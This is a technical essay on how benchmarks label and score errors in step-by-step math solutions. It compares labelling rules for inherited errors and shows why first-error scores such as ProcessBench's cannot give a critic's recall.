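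The premise graph more than tripled both models' accuracy on inherited errors, but accuracy with the full-context prompt was low partly because of the prompt's instructions. The prompt defines accumulation errors and offers them as an answer, but it also tells the model to focus only on whether the current step is valid and to mark it correct unless it finds a specific error. A step with an inherited error is valid given the earlier wrong step, so a model that followed these instructions closely would mark it correct.

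The figures also count a step as a success only if the model gives it the right type, so they don't measure recall. A model that calls step 2 a native error flags a problem but gets no credit. GPT-4o may therefore have flagged more than 13.2% of the inherited errors.

With premises, the labels for inherited errors come from the search through the graph. The models only had to find the native errors and the links between steps, so the improvement does not mean that they became better at recognising inherited errors. If they missed a native error, the steps that depended on it could all pass as correct, which probably explains why accuracy on inherited errors stays below accuracy on native ones.

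Both models did slightly better on inherited errors with their own premises than with o1-preview's, and slightly worse on correct steps. Extra links between premises and steps would have this effect, since they let an error affect more later steps. But the differences are only two or three points on roughly 50 solutions, so they may be noise.

The method's drawback is that it rejects more correct steps. In the flawed GSM8K solutions, accuracy on correct steps fell by less than two percentage points for GPT-4o and by eight for Llama 3.1 70B. The drops were larger on MATH solutions with right answers, where GPT-4o fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, Llama 3.1 70B from 96.2% to 77.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 90.6% to 51.0%.

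All the models in this test date from 2024, and a small model wrote the solutions, mostly to problems that current systems solve easily. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to today's critics. Inherited labels would still depend on native ones with a stronger model, because that dependence is built into the algorithm, but a model that made fewer mistakes in the second stage would pass on fewer.

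### Discarding unsound steps before checking the next

Other work that uses dependency graphs does not always measure inherited errors. *Graph of Verification* (2025) checks a solution block by block along a graph, but its baseline is prompted to find only the earliest error.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested inherited errors more directly, with a different method and mostly different data from PARC's. In its opening example, a problem states that x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. The solution miscopies the fraction as 3/5, multiplies out incorrectly to get 5x = 9x − 20, and then correctly derives x = 5 from that equation. The paper calls the miscopied line ungrounded, the bad multiplication invalid and the last line a propagated error. Ungrounded and invalid steps are both native errors, and a propagated error is an inherited one.

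PARC checks each step on the assumption that its premises are true, then traces errors afterwards. ARES, a method by You and colleagues, discards each claim that fails and checks later steps only against what is left. In the pen-shop solution, step 1 fails. Step 2 then fails because nothing else supports the figure of 170 pens, and step 3 fails after it. Only step 4 survives. ARES can follow an error through any number of steps this way, but its result does not show which of the six rejected steps contain mistakes of their own.

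A model is often unsure whether a step follows, so ARES works with probabilities. If the model puts the chance at 80%, ARES keeps the step as a premise with a probability of 0.8 and goes on to the next. It repeats the whole pass many times, and a step's score is its average probability of following from the claims that happened to survive. For a solution with m steps, the number of passes N has to satisfy

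N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

for every estimated score to be within ε of its exact value with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Ten steps, a margin of 0.1 and 90% confidence require 265 passes. This is the "guarantee" in the paper's title, and it covers only sampling error. If the model is wrong about whether a step follows, more passes will produce a more precise estimate of a wrong score.

You et al. built a synthetic test, ClaimTrees, from chains of abstract rules such as "H3 gives AZ". They removed one rule that a chain needs, so the step that uses it has no support and the steps after it inherit the error. In one example, the chain goes from AZ to SG by a rule that doesn't exist, then from SG to C6 by one that does. GPT-4o-mini, judging the whole chain at once, rejected the step to SG but accepted the step to C6. ARES, using the same model, rejected both steps.

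Over the whole test, ARES had an F1 score of 0.903, compared with 0.628 for the whole-chain judge. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, averaged here over sound and unsound steps. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ARES scored 0.723 and the judge scored 0.502. ARES's advantage grew with chain length. On chains of up to 50 steps, ARES with GPT-4o-mini stayed at 0.89 or above, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4.

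ARES's advantage nearly disappears on two existing benchmarks. On PRMBench, ARES scored 0.640 and the whole-chain judge 0.643. On DeltaBench, which consists of long reasoning traces, the judge did badly, but a simpler method that checks each step against all earlier claims, sound or not, scored 0.699 to ARES's 0.708. You et al. explain that errors propagate less in naturally occurring data and that annotators have not always marked the propagated errors. If the labels omit inherited errors, a critic gets no credit for finding them and may lose points because they are counted as false alarms.

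Discarding doubtful steps can also give correct later steps low scores. Suppose every step in a correct solution needs the one before it, and the model gives each a 95% chance of following when its premise is present. The 20th step then scores only 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

### False alarms that travel down the graph

A graph propagates a critic's false alarms as well as real errors. For example, if a critic wrongly rejects step 4, the list of costs, in a completely correct version of the pen-shop solution, steps 5, 6 and 7 are also marked wrong because they depend on it. One misjudgment then produces four false alarms in seven steps.

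Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, ran into this problem with a much newer model, GPT-5. They used it with PARC's method of finding premises to build ReasonDiag, a visual tool that helps people find errors in long reasoning traces. ReasonDiag checks facts by searching the web and logic by translating steps into formulas for Z3, an automatic solver. They designed both checks to flag anything doubtful. A claim counts as a factual error if the search results conflict or if there are none, and a step fails the logic check if it relies on even a small unstated assumption.

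The researchers tested it on 13 traces from DeltaBench, in which annotators had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences. Its average recall was 0.80 and its average precision 0.31. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt for each sentence had a recall of 0.66 and a precision of 0.43. On two of the traces, the tool found every error but hardly any of its alarms were real:

| Trace | Checkable sentences | ReasonDiag recall | ReasonDiag precision | Simple prompt recall | Simple prompt precision |
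|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 12 | 154 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

Chen and colleagues attribute both results mainly to an early, central statement that the tool wrongly flagged. In trace 2, a run of 18 flagged sentences stemmed from the claim that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers (sums of the form 1 + 2 + … + n). The claim is correct. For example, 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 − 6. But the web search had returned a related but not equivalent statement, which the tool treated as a refutation. Another run in the same trace was 98 sentences long. Across all 13 traces, about 44% of the false alarms were propagated.

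The researchers still prefer high recall, because a user who trusts an incomplete list of errors has to search the whole trace for the rest. They add that propagated false alarms come in connected groups, so a user can follow each one back to its source and check that one statement. The display helps by showing a step's own verdict separately from its dependence on an earlier error. In one session, a mathematics student saw that a final answer had inherited an error and followed the links back through a 97-step trace. At the source, the model had borrowed from the thousands digit in a subtraction without reducing that digit.

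This defence works when a person is using the tool. If a developer used the same 18 flags as penalties in training, nobody would trace them back to the triangular numbers, and the model would lose credit for 18 sentences because of one bad search result.

The same mechanism can make a critic look better than it is. Suppose a critic with the pen-shop graph finds the mistake in step 1 but misses the ones in steps 5 and 7. The graph passes the error from step 1 to steps 2, 3, 6 and 7, so the critic flags five of the six wrong steps even though it found only one of the three native errors.

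## Rules for labelling every step and how they change the error count

An annotator who reads past the first error in the pen-shop solution needs a rule for steps like step 2, which calculates correctly from a wrong number. Several published rules give different error counts for the same solution.

The table applies four rules to the pen-shop solution. The first-error rule marks only the earliest mistake. The local-validity rule marks a step wrong only if it does not follow from what it uses. The strict rule marks a step wrong if it contains a mistake or derives from one. The prefix rule marks a step wrong if the solution up to and including that step contains a mistake, so it marks every step from the first mistake onwards.

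| Step | First-error rule | Local-validity rule | Strict rule | Prefix rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 12 × 15 = 170 pens | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2: 170 − 30 = 140 pens | – | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3: 140 × 2 = $280 revenue | – | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4: The costs are $180 and $25 | – | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 5: 180 + 25 = $215 | – | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 6: 280 − 215 = $65 profit | – | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
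| 7: 65 / 215 = 35% | – | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Steps marked wrong** | **1** | **3** | **6** | **7** |

The local-validity count is the number of steps in which the solver made a mistake, while the strict count is the number of steps a reader should not rely on. Under the prefix rule, one mistake in the first line of a 50-line solution would count as 50 wrong steps.

### Hard2Verify and "error carried forward"

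School examiners often allow for "error carried forward". A pupil who gets an early part of a question wrong can still earn the marks for later parts by using the wrong value correctly. An examiner marking the pen-shop solution this way would deduct marks at steps 1, 5 and 7 but not at steps 2, 3 and 6, which matches the local-validity rule.

*Hard2Verify* (Salesforce, October 2025) instructs annotators to mark a step wrong if it is "based in any way on an incorrect past step". In the guidelines' example, a solution states that 1 + 1 = 3, then adds 5 and gets 8. Annotators must mark the second step wrong even though 3 + 5 is 8.

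The researchers took this strict view from mathematics competitions, where a solution must be entirely correct to receive full points. That standard justifies rejecting the pen-shop solution, which all four rules in the table already do at step 1, but it does not settle whether step 2 is a further error. The strict rule has a better argument in proofs, where each step is supposed to establish something that later steps can use, and a step that rests on a false claim establishes nothing even if its logic is sound.

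The guidelines also cover omissions, which are awkward to label because the missing text has no step number. If the proof as a whole leaves out a case, annotators mark its last step wrong. If the argument for an intermediate result leaves one out, they mark the step that states the result, along with every step that depends on it. The guidelines imagine a proof about all real numbers that treats positive and negative numbers separately, but covers only the integers among the positive ones. The step that concludes the positive case is then wrong. (The imagined proof also forgets zero, so its last step would be wrong as well.)

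The researchers built the benchmark from 80 problems in ten recent competitions, including the IMO and the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions and divided them into steps. After filtering, 200 solutions remained. The published percentages imply that 158 of them contain at least one wrong step, so the 780 wrong steps average about 4.9 per flawed solution. First-error labels would have recorded 158 of the 780, or 20%.

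Unlike PARC's labels, these are only "correct" or "incorrect", so we can't tell from them how many of the 780 steps contain a mistake of their own.

### Using a mistake to advance the argument

*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that falls between local validity and the strict rule. The benchmark, released in June 2026, contains 3,872 reasoning traces in which models answer questions about audio clips. Of the 23,497 steps, 9,693 (about 41%) are wrong.

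Under the audio rule, a step that follows from its immediate context is still correct if it only restates or organises what came before, even if some of that was wrong. It is wrong if it takes an earlier error as fact and uses it to advance the reasoning, for example by ruling out an answer choice or supporting an intermediate conclusion. Steps 2, 3 and 6 of the pen-shop solution all use a wrong number to calculate the next one, so the audio rule marks the same six steps wrong as the strict rule. The two rules would differ on an extra line such as "So the shop starts with 170 pens", which would be wrong under the strict rule but correct under the audio rule because it is only a restatement.

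Two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, produced the first labels. Their prompt adds the condition that a step with an incorrect claim counts as an error only if a later step on the way to the answer relies on the claim or the claim appears in the final answer. The prompt's term for such claims is "load-bearing". A mistake that the solver never uses is therefore labelled "correct". The models were also told to prefer "correct" if they were still unsure what they heard after listening again. *Hard2Verify*'s annotators, by contrast, had to record every error "no matter how minor".

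The extra condition does not fit well with the exemption for restatements. "So the shop starts with 170 pens" is false, and step 2 relies on it, so a model applying the two-part test literally would mark the line wrong.

Each wrong step in the benchmark also has one of six error types, and an inherited error takes the type of the mistake it came from. If a model imagines a dog barking and later uses the bark to choose an answer, both steps are "existence errors". This records the cause of the failure, but the totals are easy to misread because they include steps that only repeat the consequences of an earlier error. Existence errors, for example, total 3,132, about a third of all wrong steps, including these repeats. When several mistakes affect one step, as in step 6 of the pen-shop solution, the annotator must choose a single type using a fixed order of priority.

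The benchmark's prompt for critics treats inherited errors as slightly less serious than the original mistakes. Critics score each step from −1 to 1, and the suggested score is −0.6 to −0.8 for a step that carries forward a mistake scored between −0.8 and −1. In one of the prompt's examples, a recording has three speakers, but the solution includes only two. The step that misses the third voice gets −0.8, and the two later steps that count only two speakers get −0.7 each.

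### Solutions that correct themselves

Models that reason at length often notice a mistake and go back. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, wrote two rules for labelling such solutions:

- **Error propagation:** a step after an error is wrong if it neither introduces a new approach nor corrects the mistake, but builds on the erroneous steps.
- **Error cessation:** a step after an error is correct if it introduces a new approach that is free of errors, or corrects the mistake.

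One of their examples asks which of five runners had the second highest average speed. In step 5, the solution divides Briana's 4 units of distance by her 2.5 units of time and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. Steps 6 and 7 rank the runners using that figure and put Carla second. Step 8 rechecks the division but computes 2.5 divided by 4, which gives 0.625 again. Step 9 states that 4 divided by 2.5 cannot be less than 1, and steps 10 and 11 confirm that the answer is Briana.

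OpenAI's o1, which labelled the data, marked steps 5 to 8 wrong and steps 9 to 11 correct. The local-validity rule would mark only steps 5 and 8 wrong, because the rankings in steps 6 and 7 follow from the wrong speed. The prefix rule would mark steps 5 to 11 wrong, including the three that get the answer right.

The two definitions work well for this example, but they do not cover steps that are independent of an earlier error. Step 4 of the pen-shop solution comes after an error and lists the two costs. It is not error propagation, because it does not build on the number of pens. It is not error cessation either, because it corrects nothing and continues with the solver's original method. One could call the turn from revenue to costs a new approach, but then any change of subject would count as one.

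The prompt that Yang and colleagues gave to o1 leaves out the propagation rule's condition that the step builds on the error. It scores a step after a mistake 0 unless the step brings in a new idea or makes a correction. Read literally, this marks step 4 wrong and gives the pen-shop solution seven wrong steps, the same as the prefix rule. But the prompt's example describes a step that continues from an error, so o1 may have applied the narrower rule.

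The prompt also has a separate rule for the last step, which scores 1 if its answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the pen-shop solver had made a different mistake in the final division and written 65 / 215 = 46%. The step would count as correct because 46% matches the reference answer, even though the division and both numbers in it would be wrong.

### Labels for prefixes

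*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (June 2026) labels prefixes, meaning the question and all the steps up to a given point, because it treats the correctness of individual later steps as ill-defined. But it also defines a wrong step as one whose conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. That definition is enough to label every step of the pen-shop solution. Steps 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 are wrong because they state false figures, and step 4 is true.

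Prefix labels are still useful for deciding whether a solution is sound so far, for instance when a system has to choose which partial solution to continue. They are less suitable for solutions like the one about the runners, where a later step can correct a mistake in the prefix. The paper limits its main analysis to reasoning without self-correction and leaves the adaptation for self-correction to an appendix.

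### First errors within sections

Long reasoning traces can have hundreds of steps, so labelling each one is expensive. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced *DeltaBench*, a benchmark in which annotators judged sections instead of steps. GPT-4 grouped the steps of each trace into sections that each handle one subtask, such as analysing the problem or checking a result. The 1,236 traces have an average of 16 sections and a maximum of 53.

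For each section, annotators recorded whether it contained any errors. If it did, they gave the number of the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction. He and colleagues present the benchmark as a test of finding all errors instead of only the first. This is true at the level of sections, but within a section, the steps after the first wrong one are still unlabelled. There can be many such steps, because the researchers subdivided a section only if it had more than 50 steps.

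Suppose an annotator divided the pen-shop solution into revenue (steps 1 to 3), costs (steps 4 and 5) and profit (steps 6 and 7). Each section contains a native error, so the local-validity, strict and prefix rules would all mark three wrong sections. The sections are too coarse to show where the rules disagree. The disagreement returns when the annotator has to name the first wrong step in the profit section, which is step 6 if inherited errors count and step 7 if they do not. The benchmark's definition of an error does not specify whether they count. If the annotator chose step 6, the bad division in step 7 would go unrecorded.

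The size of a step also affects error counts in the other datasets. Under the strict rule, the revenue calculation counts as three wrong steps if the solver writes it in three lines, but as one if the solver writes it in a single paragraph. Error counts are therefore not directly comparable between datasets that divide solutions differently, even if the datasets use the same rule.

Some datasets label every step but do not make clear how they treat inherited errors. *ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents ProJudgeBench, a benchmark of science problems for which six experts judged 50,118 steps in 2,400 solutions and gave each wrong step one of seven error types. The types include calculation errors, misread figures and flawed reasoning, but none describes a sound calculation from a wrong value. Solutions have 20.8 steps on average and 21.6% of all steps are wrong, so the reported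 average of 6.6 wrong steps fits only if it excludes solutions without errors. Readers cannot tell from the published definitions how many of those 6.6 steps are inherited errors. For a separate training set, Ai and colleagues had GPT-4o plant errors in correct solutions and told it to evaluate each step individually, which suggests that those labels are closer to local validity.

### What a rule settles

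A few extra lines in the pen-shop solution show where the published rules part ways:

- **A silent repair:** after the mistake in step 1, the solver writes "180 − 30 = 150 pens" without comment.
- **A lucky truth:** after step 6, the solver correctly concludes from the wrong figure of $65 that the shop made a profit.
- **An unused slip:** the solver remarks that each pen cost the shop $1.10, when it cost $1, and never uses the figure.

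| Extra line | Local-validity rule | *Hard2Verify* | *AudioProcessBench* | *Beyond the First Error* | Prefix rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent repair | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Lucky truth | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Unused slip | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Even these verdicts depend on which version of a rule is used. *Hard2Verify*'s annotators could accept the silent repair because it follows from the problem statement. But the benchmark's prompt for critics requires a correct step to be consistent with all previous steps, and 180 pens is inconsistent with the 170 in step 1. A critic could therefore follow the prompt and still disagree with the human label.

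Even so, a rule weakens the argument that later steps are too ambiguous to label. Each of the full rules gives a definite label to steps 2, 3 and 6 of the pen-shop solution. Some cases are still hard to label, such as restatements, omissions and steps with more than one possible premise, but they are a much smaller group than all the steps after the first error.

The argument is right about something else, though. No rule is simply the correct one, and choosing a rule also fixes what "all errors" means. A critic's recall then depends on that choice. Suppose one critic reports only the three native errors in the pen-shop solution, and another also reports the three inherited ones:

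| Steps reported | Local-validity rule | Strict rule | Prefix rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 7 | Recall 100%, precision 100% | Recall 50%, precision 100% | Recall 43%, precision 100% |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | Recall 100%, precision 50% | Recall 100%, precision 100% | Recall 86%, precision 100% |

Both critics found every mistake that the solver made. But the first would appear to miss half the errors under the strict rule, and half of the second's reports would seem to be false alarms under the local-validity rule. A fair test has to specify which rule critics should follow, as *Hard2Verify*'s prompt does by including an instruction to mark carried-forward errors wrong. That works for language models that take instructions, but a typical PRM only outputs a score for each step, so it can only apply the rule its training labels followed.

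### Agreement on later steps

If a clear rule removes most of the ambiguity, annotators who share one should agree about later steps. There is little published evidence on this, and none of the datasets with a stated rule for inherited errors has a separate agreement figure for later steps.

The closest evidence comes from an audit of *AudioProcessBench*. Two members of the research team independently reviewed 200 traces and agreed on more than 95% of error positions and more than 85% of error types. These positions include errors after the first. But the team drew all 200 traces from the group in which the two labelling models had agreed on every step, so the audit left out the difficult cases. When the models disagreed, two people labelled the trace and a third settled any differences. If all three gave inconsistent labels, Zhao, Yan and colleagues discarded the trace. The finished benchmark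 therefore leaves out some of the traces on which people found the rule hardest to apply.

For *Beyond the First Error*, human checkers accepted 96.3% of o1's step judgments, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. The checkers had studied the labelling prompt and could see each model's verdict and explanation. Accepting a plausible explanation is easier than reaching the same verdict alone, so the 96.3% probably overstates how well two people labelling independently would agree. But the lower scores for the other two models show that the checkers did not accept everything.

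*Hard2Verify* used three rounds of review to resolve disagreements but reports no agreement rate. He et al. gave some of the same material to different groups of annotators and measured their consistency, but they did not publish the result either.

### The price of full labels

*Hard2Verify* gives the clearest idea of the time and expertise needed to label every step of a difficult proof. Labelling 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes a step. An average solution took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review, and the longest took up to four hours. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. The annotators could also consult official solutions and use software and language models.

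Only part of this work comes from going past the first error. Even to find only the first errors, an annotator has to read the 42 fully correct solutions to the end and each of the 158 flawed ones as far as its first mistake. The extra work is in the remaining steps of the flawed solutions, and nobody has reported how long those took. Some may have been quick under the strict rule, because once an annotator sees that a step depends on a false lemma, they can mark it wrong without checking its own reasoning. Under the local-validity rule, the annotator still has to check whether the step follows.

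Other teams reduced the cost by labelling sections instead of steps or by using models as annotators. *DeltaBench* labelled sections and cost about $15 per item, even with three initial annotators and two reviewers for each item. *AudioProcessBench* used two models for its first labels, and people checked only a sample of the traces on which the models agreed. Yang and colleagues used o1 to label 1.7 million training samples, far more than experts could have judged at 16 minutes each.

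## Why a first-error score cannot give a critic's recall

Labelling every step is expensive, so researchers still often compare critics by how well they find the first error. Readers can easily mistake a high first-error score for high recall.

### The ProcessBench score

The ProcessBench score combines two accuracies. Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions for which the critic returns exactly the step that the annotators chose, and let *c* be the share of correct solutions for which it returns −1, meaning no error. The score is their harmonic mean:

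F1 = 2ac / (a + c)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a critic cannot score well by always objecting or never objecting. If it returns −1 every time, *c* is 100%, *a* is 0 and the score is 0. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct came close to never objecting on GSM8K. It accepted every correct solution but located only 15.5% of the first errors, for a score of 26.8. OpenAI's o1-mini located 88.9% of the first errors and accepted 97.9% of the correct solutions, for a score of 93.2.

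The name F1 is confusing here because it usually means a combination of precision and recall, as in the ARES results, and neither *a* nor *c* is a precision or recall over errors. Recall divides by the number of errors, while *a* divides by the number of flawed solutions, so a solution with ten errors counts the same in *a* as a solution with one.

Some papers report a "recall" on ProcessBench. *VeryTrace* (2026) reports an "error-detection recall" of 0.903 and a false accept rate of 9.7% for its critic on the GSM8K problems. The two figures add up to 1, which indicates that this recall is the share of flawed solutions that the critic rejected. A solution with three errors counts as detected if the critic rejects it.

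A critic must also object to the right step to score on a flawed ProcessBench solution. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish a critic that accepts a flawed solution from one that rejects it but names the wrong step, though both get zero.

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a first-error benchmark for science and logic problems, divides the failures differently. With its thinking mode off, GPT-5.5 flagged a step before the first error in 41.7% of the flawed solutions and passed over the first error in another 18.1%. For the PRM Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the figures were 16.6% and 56.7%. The PRM missed far more first errors, but a critic that misses the first error might find nothing wrong with the solution or might find every error after it.

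### A missing label and a missing question

A ProcessBench result can't show a critic's recall because the labels omit later errors, so reports of those errors can't be checked against them. The task also accepts only one index, and the prompt instructs the model to return it once it finds an error, so a model that follows the prompt has no need to look for later ones. PRMs score every step, but researchers keep only the earliest flag.

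Measuring recall requires changing both the labels and the prompt. If experts labelled every step but kept the prompt, even a perfect critic would report only one error per solution, which would limit its recall on Hard2Verify to about 20%. If the prompt asked for every error but the labels stayed the same, nobody could score the additional reports.

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) fills in the missing labels by assuming that every ProcessBench step after the first error is incorrect, though it acknowledges that this may not reflect how reasoning really unfolds. This assumption is the prefix rule, and it adds no information to the original index.

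*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for training labels obtained with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Part of its training reward is the share of incorrect steps that the critic labels incorrect, which has the form of a recall. But on the pen-shop solution, a critic that reported exactly the solver's three mistakes would get only 3/7. To get 7/7, it would also have to flag step 4, which is correct.

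Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues told every model to mark all steps after the first error incorrect, so they used first-error accuracy on PRMBench. The benchmark's own score, which measures how well a model finds individual wrong steps, would have penalised the models for following that instruction.

### Four critics on the pen-shop solution

Suppose four critics read the pen-shop solution and list the steps they consider wrong. The first-error score depends only on the earliest step on each list.

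| Critic | Steps reported | First-error result | Recall of native errors | Recall under the strict rule | Precision for native errors | Precision under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Right | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| B | 1, 5, 7 | Right | 3/3 | 3/6 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| C | 1 to 7 | Right | 3/3 | 6/6 | 3/7 | 6/7 |
| D | 5, 7 | Wrong | 2/3 | 2/6 | 2/2 | 2/2 |

A, B and C all get full marks, although B finds three times as many of the solver's mistakes as A. D finds twice as many as A but scores zero. D would rank last on a benchmark made up of solutions like this one.

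C has perfect recall under both rules because it flags every step. Its flag on step 4 is a false alarm under either rule, and so are its flags on steps 2, 3 and 6 if only native errors count. These false alarms don't lower C's first-error result, because they all come after step 1. A critic that flagged every step of every solution would do badly on ProcessBench as a whole, because it would reject all the correct solutions. But a critic that flagged every step from the first error onwards, and nothing in correct solutions, would get a perfect score. The benchmark therefore penalises false alarms only in correct solutions and before the first error in flawed ones.

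The ranking of real critics can also depend on the measure. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests critics on the work of AI agents that use tools, reports accuracy over all steps separately from first-error accuracy. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview scored 78.3% on all steps and 55.0% on first errors. GPT-5.2-Chat scored lower on all steps, at 74.8%, but higher on first errors, at 61.1%.

Task difficulty also affects the two measures differently. Gemini's accuracy over all steps was 2.9 points lower on the more complex tasks in GAIA than on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, while its first-error accuracy was 16.8 points lower. Accuracy over all steps is not recall either, because it gives credit for accepting correct steps. Still, these results give little reason to expect that the critic with the best first-error score will also be best at judging the other steps.

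### How much the score leaves open

A first-error result gives only wide bounds on recall. Suppose a critic checks *m* flawed solutions, marks only the first error in *h* of them, and accepts the rest as correct. Solution *i* has nᵢ steps, and its first error is at step kᵢ.

The critic has found *h* wrong steps, but the total number of wrong steps is unknown. It is at least *m*, because every flawed solution has at least one. The steps before the first error are correct, so solution *i* has at most nᵢ − kᵢ + 1 wrong steps. This gives

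h / Σ(nᵢ − kᵢ + 1) ≤ recall ≤ h / m

For example, a critic might identify the first error in 80 of 100 flawed solutions that each have five steps after that error.

- **Lower limit:** if every later step is wrong, there are 100 × 6 = 600 wrong steps, and recall is 80/600, or 13%.
- **Upper limit:** if no later step is wrong, there are 100 wrong steps, and recall is 80/100, or 80%.

The labels and the critic's answers are the same in both cases. If the critic named a later step in the other 20 solutions instead of accepting them, the range would be 14% to 83%.

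Now suppose the critic can report as many steps as it likes. It finds the same 80 first errors and also flags 100 of the 500 later steps. In general, if there are *N* later steps and the critic flags *F* of them, the limits are

h / (m + N − F) ≤ recall ≤ (h + F) / (m + F)

- **Lower limit:** all 100 extra flags are false alarms, and the 400 later steps that the critic did not flag are all wrong. There are then 100 + 400 = 500 wrong steps, and recall is 80/500, or 16%.
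- **Upper limit:** all 100 extra flags are right, and no other later step is wrong. There are then 100 + 100 = 200 wrong steps, and recall is 180/200, or 90%.

The range has grown from 67 to 74 percentage points. The critic has given more information about the solutions, but we cannot confirm any of it from the labels.

These numbers are close to those in the real benchmark. On the OlympiadBench problems in ProcessBench, o1-mini located the first error in 80.2% of 661 flawed solutions, or 530 of them. The solutions average 8.9 steps. If the first error comes at the fourth step on average, the middle of the range where most first errors fall, the flawed solutions contain about 661 × 5.9 = 3,900 steps from the first error onwards. The lower limit on recall is then 530/3,900, or 14%.

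True recall depends partly on the labelling rule. It would be near the lower limit under the strict rule for solutions in which each step uses the one before. It would be near the upper limit under the local-validity rule if solvers rarely made a second mistake.

### Why first errors are not a fair sample

The limits above hold however errors are distributed. First errors differ from other errors in ways that are likely to affect how easy they are to find. A critic's success rate on them is therefore probably a worse estimate of its recall when asked for a full list than it would be if first errors were a random sample of all errors.

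First errors come early. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, point out that their positions follow a geometric distribution if every step has the same chance *p* of being wrong:

P(first error at step k) = (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ p

The first error can only be at step *k* if the previous k − 1 steps are all correct, which becomes less likely as *k* grows. For a seven-step solution with a 20% chance of a native error at each step, independent of the others, the formula gives:

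| Step | Chance of a native error | Chance that the first error is here | Share of native errors here that are first errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 51% |
| 7 | 20% | 5% | 26% |

Such a solution has 1.4 native errors on average. First-error labels would record 56% of them, but only about a quarter of those in the last step. This matters if the difficult part of an argument comes late, as in the proof about circles, whose fatal gap was in its final step.

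The steps before a first error are also all correct, so a critic checking that error can rely on them. Any later step comes after at least one mistake. If the step inherits that mistake, the experiments with premise graphs suggest that critics will often struggle to judge it.

In other cases, the first error is the harder one to find. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, describe mistakes that look plausible given the preceding text and become visible only when later steps build on them. A critic that reads in order may then reject the later step instead, and it gets no credit even though it has noticed a real problem. Their method checks whether the earlier text supports each step and whether that step can support the next one.

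Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found in *GPRM* that a critic without access to later steps located the first error in 49.2% of cases, put it in the wrong place in 37.6% and missed it in 13.2%. Access to the later steps cut the share of wrong locations to 15.7%. They attribute much of the improvement to exploratory steps that look wrong at first but turn out to be useful. Locating the first error therefore involves judging what came before it and what it led to, and a critic could be poor at this but good at spotting a wrong sum in step 5.

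Later errors may be harder or easier to find than first ones, so no fixed adjustment can turn a first-error score into an estimate of recall.

Counting one error per solution also gives too little weight to solutions with many errors. Suppose 50 solutions have one error each and 50 have nine each. A critic that finds every error in the first group and none in the second locates half of the first errors but only 50 of the 500 total errors, so its recall is 10%. Something like this could happen in practice if the solutions with the most errors were attempts at the hardest problems, which are also the hardest for the critic.

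The benchmarks also leave out some of the most debatable first errors, because researchers discard solutions that annotators cannot agree on. LSR-Ben lost about 15% of its solutions during annotation, and ProcessBench lost about 30%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the solutions they discarded may have been for particularly challenging problems.

### ProcessBench scores in 2026

The best average scores reported in 2026 are in the mid-80s. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists scores averaging 86.3 over the four subsets for FlexiVe, a critic built on a 14-billion-parameter model. The table also includes o1-mini's 2024 result.

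| Critic | Average F1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (2024) | 87.9 | Zheng and colleagues |
| FlexiVe | 86.3 | *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| Gemini-3.8-flash, thinking | 84.4 | Sun and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
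| DeepSeek-v3.2, thinking | 81.0 | Sun and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 80.1 | Sun and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |

o1-mini is unlikely to be a better critic than models released two years later. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, since Zheng and colleagues asked for a single index, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked for a label on every step and an overall verdict. Critics and annotators may also disagree about which imperfections count as errors, particularly when a step is true but poorly justified.

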